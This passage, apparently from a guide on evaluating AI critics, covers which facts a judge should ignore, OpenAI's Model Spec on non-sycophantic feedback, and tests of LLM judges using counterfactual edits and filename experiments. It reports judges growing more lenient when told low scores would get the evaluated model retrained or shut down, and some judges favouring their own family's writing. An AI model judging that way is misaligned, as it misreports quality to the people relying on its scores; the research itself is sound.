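These gains are small enough that some of them may be chance. They also disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer. Averaging alone reached 81.5%, and averaging with an example of a weak answer reached 81.7%. The example apparently made single scores less noisy, but averaging reduces noise more, at about five times the cost. A scored example is therefore most useful when the budget allows only one score per answer.

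### When the machine's score comes first

AI critics can also anchor people. An editor may see a critic's score before opening the manuscript, much as police officers see a computer's confidence score when they search for a suspect's face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people saw a photo of a criminal and three possible matches, supposedly chosen by facial recognition software. The researchers had randomly assigned the three faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

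Participants rated each face's similarity to the criminal on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the face with the score of 98 a 4.21, the one with 90 a 3.58 and the one with 84 a 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Among the 110 people who picked someone, each face got about a third of the choices. All of those choices were wrong, since all three faces presumably belonged to innocent people.

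The face with the highest score always came first on the page, so part of the effect on similarity may come from its position. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint database search before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

The participants in the face experiment had no training and were judging faces rather than manuscripts, so editors may respond differently. But if an editor's opinion of a story shifts towards the critic's score in the same way, a publisher who averages the two will count the critic's errors more than once, and may take the close agreement as a sign that both are right.

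## Deciding what the critic should ignore and what it needs to know

An editor who plans to average a critic's score with their own loses nothing by reading the manuscript before looking at the critic's score. Other information is harder to do without. A critic that isn't told a story is for six-year-olds may complain that the sentences are too simple, and one that isn't told a proof is a first-year student's homework may recommend a textbook the student can't follow. Developers therefore have to decide what a critic needs to know before they withhold anything from it.

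### A rule for relevance

A fact should affect the critic's output only if changing the fact would change the right answer to the question asked. You can test this by imagining that one fact is different and the rest of the submission is the same. A different author's name wouldn't make a story better or worse. But if the story were for adults instead of six-year-olds, its simple sentences might be a weakness, so the critic needs to know the audience.

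What to ignore depends on the question, which is why American courts can keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision on guilt and still use it in sentencing. People who send work to an AI critic mostly want to know how good the work is, what this writer should do next, or whether they can rely on the result.

A work's quality depends on the work itself and the purpose it has to serve. Deciding whether to rely on a result means deciding what to believe, so it should take into account all the available evidence, including evidence from outside the work. A mathematician's past mistakes can't make a new proof invalid, but they are a reason to trust it less until someone has checked it.

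An author's name may help a critic score a paper more accurately when the paper's quality is unclear, since Nobel laureates presumably write better papers than most people. But the score would then partly reflect the author's earlier papers, and a reader couldn't tell how much. An editor who also knows the name would count it twice. A good score would also improve the author's reputation, which would then raise the next score. The author's record does count when someone will see only the score and wants the best possible guess about whether to rely on the paper.

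Christian and Mazor treat a decision as fair if the model makes it without the potentially biasing information. That is reasonable for the decisions they studied, such as whether to approve a loan without knowing the applicant's race and gender. But it assumes someone already knows which information is biasing. For example, if a developer hid the intended audience of a children's book, the blind score would be the wrong one to use.

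The table applies the rule to thirteen facts that often accompany a submission. Each cell shows whether the fact should affect the answer.

| Fact | How good is this work? | What should this writer do next? | Can I rely on this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's name | No | No | Only to look up a track record |
| Institution | No | Only for practical advice, such as what equipment to use | Weakly, if there is no better evidence |
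| Human or AI origin | Not for craft; disputed for meaning and worth | Yes | Yes, if people and AI make different errors |
| User's stake | No | For tone and choice of advice | Yes, if it is a motive to mislead |
| Earlier score | No | Only with its reasons | Yes, if it is independent and nobody counts it again |
| Filename | No | No | No |
| Order of presentation | No | No | No |
| Length and formatting | Only through their effect on readers, or if the task sets limits | Yes | No |
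| Genre | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it sets the standard of proof |
| Intended audience | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Author's level | No, unless the question is how good the work is for that level | Yes | Only if there is no track record |
| Revision history | No | Yes | Yes, if it shows what someone has checked |
| Track record | No | Yes, for recurring faults | Yes |

### The disputed cells

Length and formatting are part of the work, so changing them changes other things too, as when a story is cut by half. The critic can still respond to the effects of length. Repetition that bores the reader is a fault, and so is submitting 9,000 words to a contest with a 5,000-word limit, but an explanation doesn't become more convincing because it is longer or has more headings.

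The order in which the critic reads two rival stories is irrelevant if software chose it, but the order of chapters in a novel matters because the author chose it and readers will experience it. A filename isn't useful to the critic, but it can reveal other facts from the table. For example, "rejected_final_v7" reveals both the revision history and an earlier verdict.

It is harder to decide whether the critic should be told the author's level. A teacher may reasonably ask whether a poem is good for a ten-year-old. This is a problem only if the critic answers that question without saying so when someone asked whether the poem is good. A ten-year-old who hears that their poem is excellent may enter it in an adult competition. The critic should state which standard it is using and not guess the author's level from a name or a few spelling mistakes.

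Even people who value a story partly because a human wrote it don't need the critic to judge who wrote it. The organisers of a prize for human writing are entitled to exclude machines, but they can make this a condition of entry and check it separately. If the critic takes a point off because it suspects AI writing, someone reading the score can't tell whether the story was clumsy or was good but marked down for its suspected author.

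A user's stake in the work can matter a great deal when a reader decides how far to rely on it. A company that tests its own drug has a motive to leave out unfavourable results, so a careful reader will want to see the full data. But the motive doesn't make the company's arithmetic wrong, so a critic that finds no statistical error should report that. The reader can then add the conflict of interest to the other reasons for caution.

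A researcher's institution is a poor substitute for more specific facts. A university's reputation might suggest that a laboratory can make a difficult measurement, but a description of the equipment is better evidence and doesn't penalise a capable group at an unknown university.

### Verdict and delivery

The middle column has more entries marked "yes" than the first because advice has to suit the person who will follow it. Suppose a critic finds four problems in a short story: the narrator contradicts herself, the opening is slow, the ending is abrupt and there are fourteen typing errors. The critic should find the same four problems whoever wrote the story, but its advice can differ. A beginner might do best to fix the contradiction first, with some help on how to track what a narrator knows. A professional with a deadline tomorrow may want one line on each problem. If the story is about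 the author's dead father, the critic can be gentler.

The verdict here is the list of faults and how serious each one is, while the delivery is the tone, the order and the choice of what to work on first. Severity must be part of the verdict because polite wording can make a serious fault sound optional. If a critic writes "you might consider" about a contradiction that ruins the plot, it has changed the verdict, even if the contradiction is on the list.

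Choosing which faults to mention is the difficult part of delivering feedback. A beginner may give up after reading forty criticisms, so it makes sense to start with two. But the critic misleads the beginner if it lets them believe there are only two. To avoid this, it can record the full list first, then tell the beginner that it has picked the most useful points and will give the rest on request.

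OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar position. The October 2025 version counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. On questions with objective answers, the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should be constructive and act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise.

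OpenAI illustrates this with a user asking for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The acceptable reply praises the specific details and suggests adding something sensory, such as the warmth of the fries. It also mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, but says this is fine in a modern haiku. The unacceptable reply is just as friendly but doesn't mention the syllable pattern.

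In another example, a user asks about a short definition of the American electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects both a reply that calls the definition great and one that adopts the user's low opinion and dwells unconstructively on what is missing. The acceptable reply calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller version could include.

OpenAI's 2025 rule about phrasing covers objective questions, which leaves a gap for creative work. For subjective questions, the model should explain its interpretation and give reasons. OpenAI doesn't explicitly require it to list the same faults in a story no matter who asks, although the haiku example points in that direction. That stricter requirement seems better for an AI critic. Critics may reasonably disagree about whether an opening is slow, but a critic's judgment shouldn't depend on whether the user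 wrote the story.

The Spec's rules on what users can change also fit the distinction between verdict and delivery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change a model's tone and style implicitly, through hints in the conversation, but can change its truthfulness and objectivity only through an explicit instruction, so that these don't "quietly drift based on vibes". By this standard, the note "I wrote this" may soften a critic's tone but not its judgement. A user who explicitly instructs the critic to "tell me only what works" is in effect asking a different question, and the critic can answer with a list of strengths as long as it doesn't present the list as a full assessment.

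OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when someone asks for help with the style of a proof and assumes the proof is correct. In October, OpenAI announced a larger revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

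Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version removes most of the detailed style rules and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default than style. Users can explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but it should not do so just because it thinks they want to hear it. Users therefore get more control over how feedback is delivered, while the model's assessment stays about as protected from their preferences as before.

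The new version also has guidance on using memories of earlier conversations, which could affect a critic that knows a writer's previous drafts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. The acceptable reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give it too much weight. A critic could treat a writer's stated goals the same way. If a novelist said in March that she wanted shorter chapters and sends a long one in June, the critic can ask about the length, but the old remark doesn't make the chapter worse.

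Another new principle is that when a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work for them, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose, without lecturing. The author's level and goals can therefore affect whether a writing critic rewrites a paragraph or explains how to rewrite it.

The revision's value as practical guidance is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it philosophically similar to the old version and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The older version's haiku example has the same problem, since few people would defend hiding a syllable count. A grieving author with a dull story would be a harder case. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so developers still have to test what a model does.

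### What a clean report on a proof is worth

Track records show most clearly why the question matters. Suppose an AI critic catches 70% of faulty proofs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It finds nothing wrong with the latest proofs by two mathematicians, one of whom makes an error in 5% of her proofs and the other in 40% of his.

Of 1,000 proofs by the careful author, 50 are faulty. The critic misses 15 of them and passes 855 of the 950 sound ones, so 15 of the 870 clean reports are wrong, or 1.7%. Of 1,000 proofs by the careless author, 400 are faulty. The critic misses 120 of them and passes 540 of the 600 sound ones, so 120 of the 660 clean reports are wrong, or 18%.

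| Chance that the proof contains an error | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critic reads it | 5% | 40% |
| After a clean report | 1.7% | 18% |
| After the critic flags an error | 27% | 82% |

An engineer who wants to build something on the result should therefore treat the two clean reports very differently. But the critic did exactly the same thing in both cases. In terms of odds, a clean report multiplies the odds of an error by

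(1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3

whoever the author is. The careful author's odds fall from 1 in 19 against a sound proof to 1 in 57, and the careless author's from 2 to 3 down to 2 to 9. The track record supplies the starting odds and the critic supplies the factor of a third.

Whether step 3 of a proof follows from step 2 doesn't depend on who wrote it. If step 3 divides by zero, it is invalid even if a very reliable mathematician wrote it. A critic that sees a respected name might assume that an unfamiliar step is a standard result it doesn't know. It would do better to report that it couldn't verify the step and let the reader decide how much to trust the author.

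If the critic considered the author's track record in its own judgement, the calculation would also be wrong. Suppose the critic gives the careful author the benefit of the doubt, so it catches only 40% of her faulty proofs and wrongly flags 2% of her sound ones. The chance of an error after a clean report is then 3.1%. A reader who still believes the critic catches 70% of faulty proofs would calculate 1.7%, a little over half the true risk.

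It is better to leave any allowance for false alarms to the people who receive the report, because they can't undo one that the critic has already made without telling them. Having the critic make it is tempting because, when it flags a proof by the careful author, it is wrong almost three times out of four, which would annoy her. But the recipients can allow for that themselves, for example by asking her to explain the step before they reject the proof.

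It is less clear whether an author's track record should affect how hard the critic looks, because that depends on the purpose of the review. A company that wants to avoid mistakes should probably spend more of its checking on careless authors. In a competition, where the purpose is to compare people's work, the critic should give every entry equal effort. Searching one entrant's work three times would be unfair because it will tend to turn up more faults, including imaginary ones.

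The starting odds also need to come from checks of the author's earlier work. A 5% error rate on short lemmas may be a poor guide to a hundred-page proof by the same person, and a general reputation for care isn't an error rate. New authors have no record, so a reader who demands one will never rely on their work. A second independent check of a new author's work is more useful than a guess based on where they studied.

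### Radiologists and the patient's history

Doctors have long disagreed about whether radiologists should know a patient's history before reading a scan. The history might show radiologists where to look, or lead them to see what they expect. Loy and Irwig reviewed the research in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (2004) and found that clinical information made radiologists more accurate. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (2020), though the studies differed too much to combine into one estimate.

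In one of those studies, seven readers looked at 50 X-rays of injured limbs. They were right in 72.3% of readings when the request described the injury only in general terms, such as an injured hand, and in 80.3% when it gave the exact location of the symptoms. In another study, nine readers looked at children's X-rays. They scored 0.675 on a measure of accuracy without any clinical history and 0.745 when they received it before looking at the image. When they received it after looking, they scored 0.693, which was not significantly better than having none. The history seems to have helped them mainly by guiding where they looked.

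The question on the request form can matter even more. In a study of 79 neck scans, six radiologists described a particular abnormality every time the request included a question about it, and never otherwise. Someone who sends an AI critic a manuscript with only the word "thoughts?" may miss a lot of useful feedback for the same reason.

Context can also mislead. In one study, radiologists reported on CT scans before and after seeing the original request. The request contained wrong information in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate. In another study, radiologists saw more signs of a lung infection on ambiguous X-rays of healthy children when the history suggested one. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes mixed findings, with some studies reporting more false positives. It mentions anchoring as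 a possible reason.

Some of the apparent benefit may come from how researchers measure it. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers assessed scans from 84 patients, most of whom had a known cancer. Their accuracy in detecting the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87% when they had clinical information. If that information mentioned the cancer, they could have given the right answer without seeing anything more on the scan. A referring doctor, who already knows the history, would learn nothing from those answers.

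The standard used for comparison can create a similar problem. *Validation of malaria-attributed deaths using verbal autopsy studies* describes research on autopsies that use small tissue samples. Adding clinical data made 30 more of 264 diagnoses match the reference diagnosis. But the reference diagnosis also relied on clinical data, so some extra agreement was likely even if the new diagnoses were no better.

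*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* proposes a fairer comparison. The referring doctor combines the history with the radiologist's report whether or not the radiologist knew the history, so researchers should compare the accuracy of that combination in both cases. If the history has already influenced the radiologist's report, the doctor may count it twice, as with the mathematician's track record. The same comparison would suit an AI critic whose report goes to an editor who knows the author.

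Radiology also exposes a weakness in the relevance rule. Knowing where a patient feels pain helps a radiologist find a fracture, but a strict reading of the rule would exclude that information because it doesn't change whether the bone is broken. The rule suits a critic that notices everything, and real critics miss things. Telling a critic that "two readers got lost in chapter three" can make it more accurate, but the critic may then invent a problem there to match. It is reasonable to allow such hints when someone will check the result against the text, and to withhold them when the critic is ranking submissions and only some have them.

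### Parody and pastiche

A critic that doesn't know it is reading a parody of a bad thriller may object to the clichés. A reader might answer that a good parody makes its purpose obvious, and that the critic should judge only what is in the text. That view has a long history in literary criticism. Wimsatt and Beardsley argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work.

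The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the best-known reply in *Categories of Art* (1970). He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which have the same colours and shapes as Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded in relief, each one differently. People in that society would see Picasso's flat version as a guernica with no relief, and might find it cold or lifeless. It seems violent and dynamic to us because we expect paintings to be flat and pay attention to the figures instead.

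Walton concluded that what we perceive in a work depends on the category in which we perceive it. Some features are standard for a category, as flatness is for painting, and we hardly notice them. The features that vary from work to work give each one its character. Two people can look at the same object, notice everything in it, and still disagree about whether it is lively if they place it in different categories. Some categories are more correct than others. Walton's reasons for preferring one included how well the work fits it, whether the work is better when seen that way, what the artist intended, and whether the category was established in the artist's society. The last two are facts about the work's origin that a viewer can't always learn from the object.

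A critic can learn that a story is a parody of hard-boiled detective fiction without learning who wrote it. The experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style* depended on knowing the category, since nobody could fault GPT-4's lipogram for containing the letter "e" without knowing that the exercise banned it. The category also determines whether the irregular syllable count in OpenAI's haiku example is a mistake or a modern variation.

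An author can use a category as an excuse, for example by relabelling a failed thriller as satire and asking for a better score. Walton's criteria offer some protection, because intention is only one of them and the story must also work as satire. A critic can therefore judge the story as satire and still conclude that it fails. If the label changes the verdict a great deal, the author may also want to know that, because readers might not realise that the book is satire.

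### Disadvantages that blinding hides

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) tested whether anonymous applications help minority candidates in France. The public employment service invited firms to take part, then randomly sent them either ordinary CVs or CVs without names and other identifying details. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods. The gap in interview rates between these candidates and others widened by roughly ten percentage points.

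Part of the explanation is that the firms volunteered. Employers who agree to such a trial may already be well disposed to minority candidates, in which case hiding names removed an advantage. The researchers also suggest that recruiters who could see a candidate's background read the weak parts of the CV more generously. A period of unemployment may be weaker evidence of low ability if employers have often turned someone down unfairly, but recruiters can't allow for that without knowing the person's background. The result doesn't show what would happen if a law forced every employer to use anonymous CVs, including those who discriminate.

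In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues define fairness as treating similar people similarly, where "similar" depends on the task, and point out that judging similarity may require knowing which group someone belongs to. Suppose the most talented students in one community usually study engineering, while those in the wider population usually study finance. An employer who favours finance graduates without knowing which community applicants come from will overlook the best people from that community.

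This fits the relevance rule, because the group changes what the evidence means and so changes the right answer. The argument applies only where there is such a difference. Pleskac and colleagues suggest that blinded reviewers can't make allowances for underrepresented authors, but whether an allowance would be correct depends on what the conference wants to know. An author's background doesn't change which abstract is better, though it may matter if the aim is to find who would gain most from giving a talk.

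Telling a model which group someone belongs to doesn't ensure that it makes the right correction. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. Adding the person's race and gender typically raised or lowered GPT-4.1's odds of answering "yes" by a factor of about 47. When they told the models not to discriminate, both still favoured Black people on average. That could be a bias or a correction for past injustice, and comparing it with the models' blind answers doesn't show which. But if it was a correction, its size needed a justification, which nobody had given the models.

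For feedback on writing, developers can often give the critic the relevant fact without naming the group the writer belongs to. Suppose a physicist writes in her third language. Hiding her nationality won't help if the critic marks down her argument for grammatical mistakes, because the mistakes are still in the text. Revealing her nationality might make the critic patronising about the physics. The critic can judge the argument fairly if developers tell it that the journal's copy-editors will correct the English and that the score should cover only the science.

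## Testing whether a critic ignores what it should

A developer can tell a critic to score only the science in a physicist's work, but the score doesn't show whether the critic obeyed. To find out, the developer has to change the physicist's stated nationality, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this idea an exact form. A critic has counterfactual invariance to a fact if

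f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of that fact

(The original definition also allows exceptions that have zero probability.)

In the example of the short story with an earlier score attached, the fact to ignore, Z, is that score, and z and z′ are two values it could have, such as 2.5 and 4.5. X(2.5) is the whole submission with a 2.5 attached, and X(4.5) is the same submission with a 4.5. These two versions are a counterfactual pair. The critic is f, so f(X(2.5)) is its verdict on the first version. Because a language model's scores vary between readings, f has to stand for something stable, such as the average score over many readings.

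This property is demanding because it must hold for all values. A critic that treats 2.5 and 4.5 alike might still react to a 0, and no test can try every author's name. Testers can only sample the values that matter most. One test should leave the fact out entirely to give the blind baseline.

A developer also has to decide whether to change only the stated fact or also the things it would have affected. If the physicist had grown up in London, her cover sheet would name a different country, but her English would probably be different too. A critic might ignore the country on the cover sheet and still mark her down for her grammar.

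The gap between a critic's average scores for real groups of authors doesn't test invariance. Suppose that stories by famous authors deserve 3.9 on average and stories by unknown authors deserve 3.4. A critic that ignores names will produce a gap of 0.5, while one that takes half a point off every story by a famous author will produce no gap and so look fair. Ordinary data can show some signs of invariance, but a critic can show all of them without being invariant.

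### Counterfactual pairs and placebo edits

The tester first states exactly which fact the critic should ignore and where it appears. For each kind of edit, the appendix to *VoirDire* (2026) specifies the part of the text to change, the rule for changing it, and the checks that the original and edited versions must pass. To test an author's name, for example, the tester replaces the name in the byline with another, then checks that the two files are otherwise identical and that the original name doesn't also appear in a header or an acknowledgement.

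A difference between the two scores doesn't prove that the name caused it, because language models can react to almost any change in their input. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answers to 14.9% of the questions, while rewording one sentence and keeping the gender the same changed its answers to 14.1%.

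Testers therefore need placebo edits, changes that shouldn't affect anyone's judgement. If the real edit changes the name in the byline, a placebo might change "Font: Garamond" to "Font: Georgia" in the same place. The placebo should be about as large as the real edit. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text grew from 5% to 60%.

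Comparing each edit with a rewording of similar size can overturn a finding. Yang and colleagues did this when they repeated an earlier study of how a patient's gender and writing style affect a model's medical advice. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the rewording in only 5 of 120 tests, none of which involved gender. Measuring noise by having the model read the same text several times would not have been enough. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the noise, but 12 of those effects were no larger than the effect of rewording.

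This doesn't show that the models ignored gender. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a rewording can change the meaning slightly, which inflates the placebo effect and makes a real bias harder to detect. The method can still find bias. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, a model was less likely to call a woman a professor than a man with the same biography, and the effect was far too consistent to be due to chance.

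If changing the author's name lowers a score by half a point, the critic fails by the formal definition, whether the name itself caused the drop or any small edit would have. The author may not care which it was, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the critic reacts to the name, removing the name will help. If it reacts to any small change, removing the name is just another one, and averaging the scores of several harmless variants is a better idea.

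### Running the calls

Each version should go to the critic many times, always in a new conversation so that the critic never sees both versions in a pair. The order of the calls should be random, in case the service changes during the test.

If the critic ranks several works together, they should be listed in random order too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. Being listed first improved a job candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average. That was roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same ranking, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Without random order, a tester could easily confuse the effect of position with demographic bias.

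The test should also use the same set-up as the real critic, including the standing instructions, the file format and any software around the model. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge 1,520 responses and changed only a sentence in the standing instructions. When that sentence warned that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down, the judges became more lenient, by up to 9.8 percentage points. A critic that passes a test under plain instructions might therefore fail under the instructions used in practice.

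A test result also applies only to the model version that produced it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three models with their successors as judges of research proposals. Depending on the model, the update replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, though some would have changed by chance if the old model had judged twice. They suggest keeping a fixed set of works and running about 200 calls on it before trusting a new version.

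### Three measures and the noise floor

For each story, subtract the critic's average score without the fact from its average score with it. Suppose that a famous name changes four stories' scores by +0.4, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3. The signed shift is

(0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 0

and the absolute shift is

(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.35

The signed shift shows that the critic doesn't favour famous names overall, but only the absolute shift shows that the name affected all four scores. Testers need both because the absolute shift can't show whether the critic favours anyone.

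The absolute shift has a drawback, which is that noise alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose that the critic's scores for one version of a story have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the tester makes ten calls per version. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.22

If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of such a difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected absolute shift for a critic that ignores the name completely is therefore about 0.18, which is the noise floor. Halving it takes four times as many calls.

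Independent errors add as squares, so subtracting 0.18 from 0.35 would remove too much. The four changes have a mean square of 0.125, and noise accounts for about 0.05 of that. The square root of the remaining 0.075 gives a typical real change of about 0.27 points, though with only four stories this estimate is rough. Testers can also measure the noise floor directly by sending the same version in two batches and treating the batches as a pair.

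The third measure is the share of decisions that flip, for example because a story crosses a publisher's cutoff of 4. It is the easiest to explain to an author but the least sensitive. In the test with biographies, changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a rewording did, because the model's confidence in its answer was usually too high for a small shift to change it. The flip rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because a story that averages 4.0 will often cross the cutoff when it is scored again, even if nothing about it changes.

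### Setting a tolerance

No critic will show a shift of exactly zero, so testers have to set a tolerance based on how people use the scores. If editors treat stories that differ by less than 0.2 as equally good, a tolerance of 0.1 may be reasonable. Testers should choose the tolerance before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick one that the critic passes.

An ordinary significance test can't show that a critic ignores what it should, because it only looks for evidence that the shift isn't zero. A test with too few trials can miss a real shift, and as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains, failing to find a difference is not evidence that two things are equivalent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that in a test this large, even an effect far too small to matter will look significant.

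An equivalence test checks whether the shift is smaller than the tolerance. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 0.1, one test has to rule out a shift of +0.1 or more, and the other a shift of −0.1 or less. In practice, the critic passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.1 and +0.1, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval crosses either limit, the tester needs more data.

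Vohra and Ravikiran got two of these outcomes in one study. They tested whether the models ranked minority applicants lower, and set a tolerance of 0.067 positions, the largest penalty an earlier study had reported. For hiring, the data ruled out any penalty above 0.052 positions, so the models passed. For lending and triage, the data ruled out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so those results were inconclusive.

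The absolute shift needs its own tolerance. Otherwise a critic could pass by helping half the authors and harming the other half.

### One text under six filenames

In October 2026, Popov tested whether a filename affects how models judge writing (*Same Text, Different Filename*). He used four of his own unpublished texts: a teaching assignment, part of a popular book, an overview of junior chess in Wales and an economics exam answer. He chose mediocre texts so that scores had room to rise. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text from 0 to 10 under the filename "Document" and under five others that added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini".

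To decide how many calls to make, Popov first ran a pilot with another model, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.536. He wanted a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level. The number of readings this requires under each filename is

N = k × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1²

The values 1.96 and 1.28 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% level and the 90% chance. The factor k is the sum of the squared weights of the filenames being compared. Comparing Chen with Sergey gives weights of 1 and −1, so k = 2. Comparing a model's own name with the average of its two rivals gives 1, −½ and −½, so k = 1.5. Comparing the average of the three AI names with the average of "Document" and Sergey gives k = 0.83.

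For Chen against Sergey, N is about 604. Spread over four texts, that makes 151 readings of each text under each filename. Popov's own figure is 152, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The other two comparisons needed 114 and 63, so he used 152 for everything, which came to

3 models × 4 texts × 6 filenames × 152 readings = 10,944 scores

The average effects were small, mostly 0.2 points or less. The table shows two of the comparisons for each text. The last two columns are averages of the four results, and the signed shifts may differ from Popov's by a hundredth because of rounding.

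| Model and comparison | Assignment | Book | Chess | Exam answer | Signed shift | Absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own name against rivals | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, own name against rivals | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, own name against rivals | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
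| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Chen against Sergey | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Chen against Sergey | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Chen against Sergey | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

Sonnet's first row shows real shifts that mostly cancel in the average. The name "Claude" lowered a text's score by a tenth of a point on average, but it raised the exam answer's score by 0.75 and lowered the book's by 0.56. With 152 readings per version, chance would add only a few hundredths of a point to the absolute shift.

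The results also show why statistical significance isn't enough. Gemini's preference for its own name was significant, but its 95% interval ran from 0.019 to 0.073, within a tolerance of 0.1. An average shift of 0.1 can still matter near a cutoff. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Sonnet's scores, so such a shift could mean that one reading in ten jumped from 3.5 to 4.5.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Popov's figures imply that Sonnet scored texts with AI names and texts with the name Sergey about equally, and both about 0.25 points above plain "Document", so it seems to have marked down the file that didn't name anyone. Comparing the AI names with the average of "Document" and Sergey instead gives them a 0.12-point advantage, which looks like a preference for AI.

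The first experiment had no placebo, such as "Document from Tuesday". The effects change sign from text to text, which is roughly what one would expect if the models react unpredictably to any small edit, as Yang and colleagues found. So the large effects for individual texts may have little to do with bias for or against Claude or Chen.

Popov had planned to vary real filenames, but the service that passed his requests to the models removed them, so he wrote the filename into the prompt instead. He then used Sonnet and the exam answer to check whether this mattered. When he sent the text through that service, adding Claude's name raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he pasted the text into Anthropic's own software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58. With real uploaded files, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was a small check on one text, but the label's effect varied with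 how the text reached the model.

### Ninety more texts

More readings can't make up for a sample of only four texts, so for the second study Popov reduced the readings to 12 per version and had the three model families write 90 texts from 30 briefs. He also added the filenames "v2" and "from Catherine". The same three models gave 25,920 scores.

| Result | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
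|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points for its own family's writing, plain filename | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| Own name against rivals' names, on its own family's writing | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| AI names against human names | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Share of the filename effect that is the same for every text | 64% | 18% | 63% |

The first row adjusts for each judge's severity and each family's writing quality. GPT and Gemini favoured their own family's writing even when the filename gave no hint of the author, while Sonnet marked its own family's writing down. For GPT and Gemini, this preference was much larger than the effect of having their own name on the file.

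All three models now scored files with AI names about a tenth of a point lower than files with human names. The last row divides the variance of the filename effects into a part that is the same for every text and a part that depends on the text. For Sonnet, over four-fifths of the variance depended on the text, much as in the first study, so the earlier result wasn't peculiar to Popov's own writing. Adding a tenth of a point to the score of every file with an AI name would therefore remove little of the filename's effect on Sonnet's scores.

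### When the fact is part of the writing

A tester can change a filename without changing the text, but testing whether a critic penalises the physicist's argument because of her English requires rewriting the text in different English. Language models can do this easily, though they tend to change other things as well.

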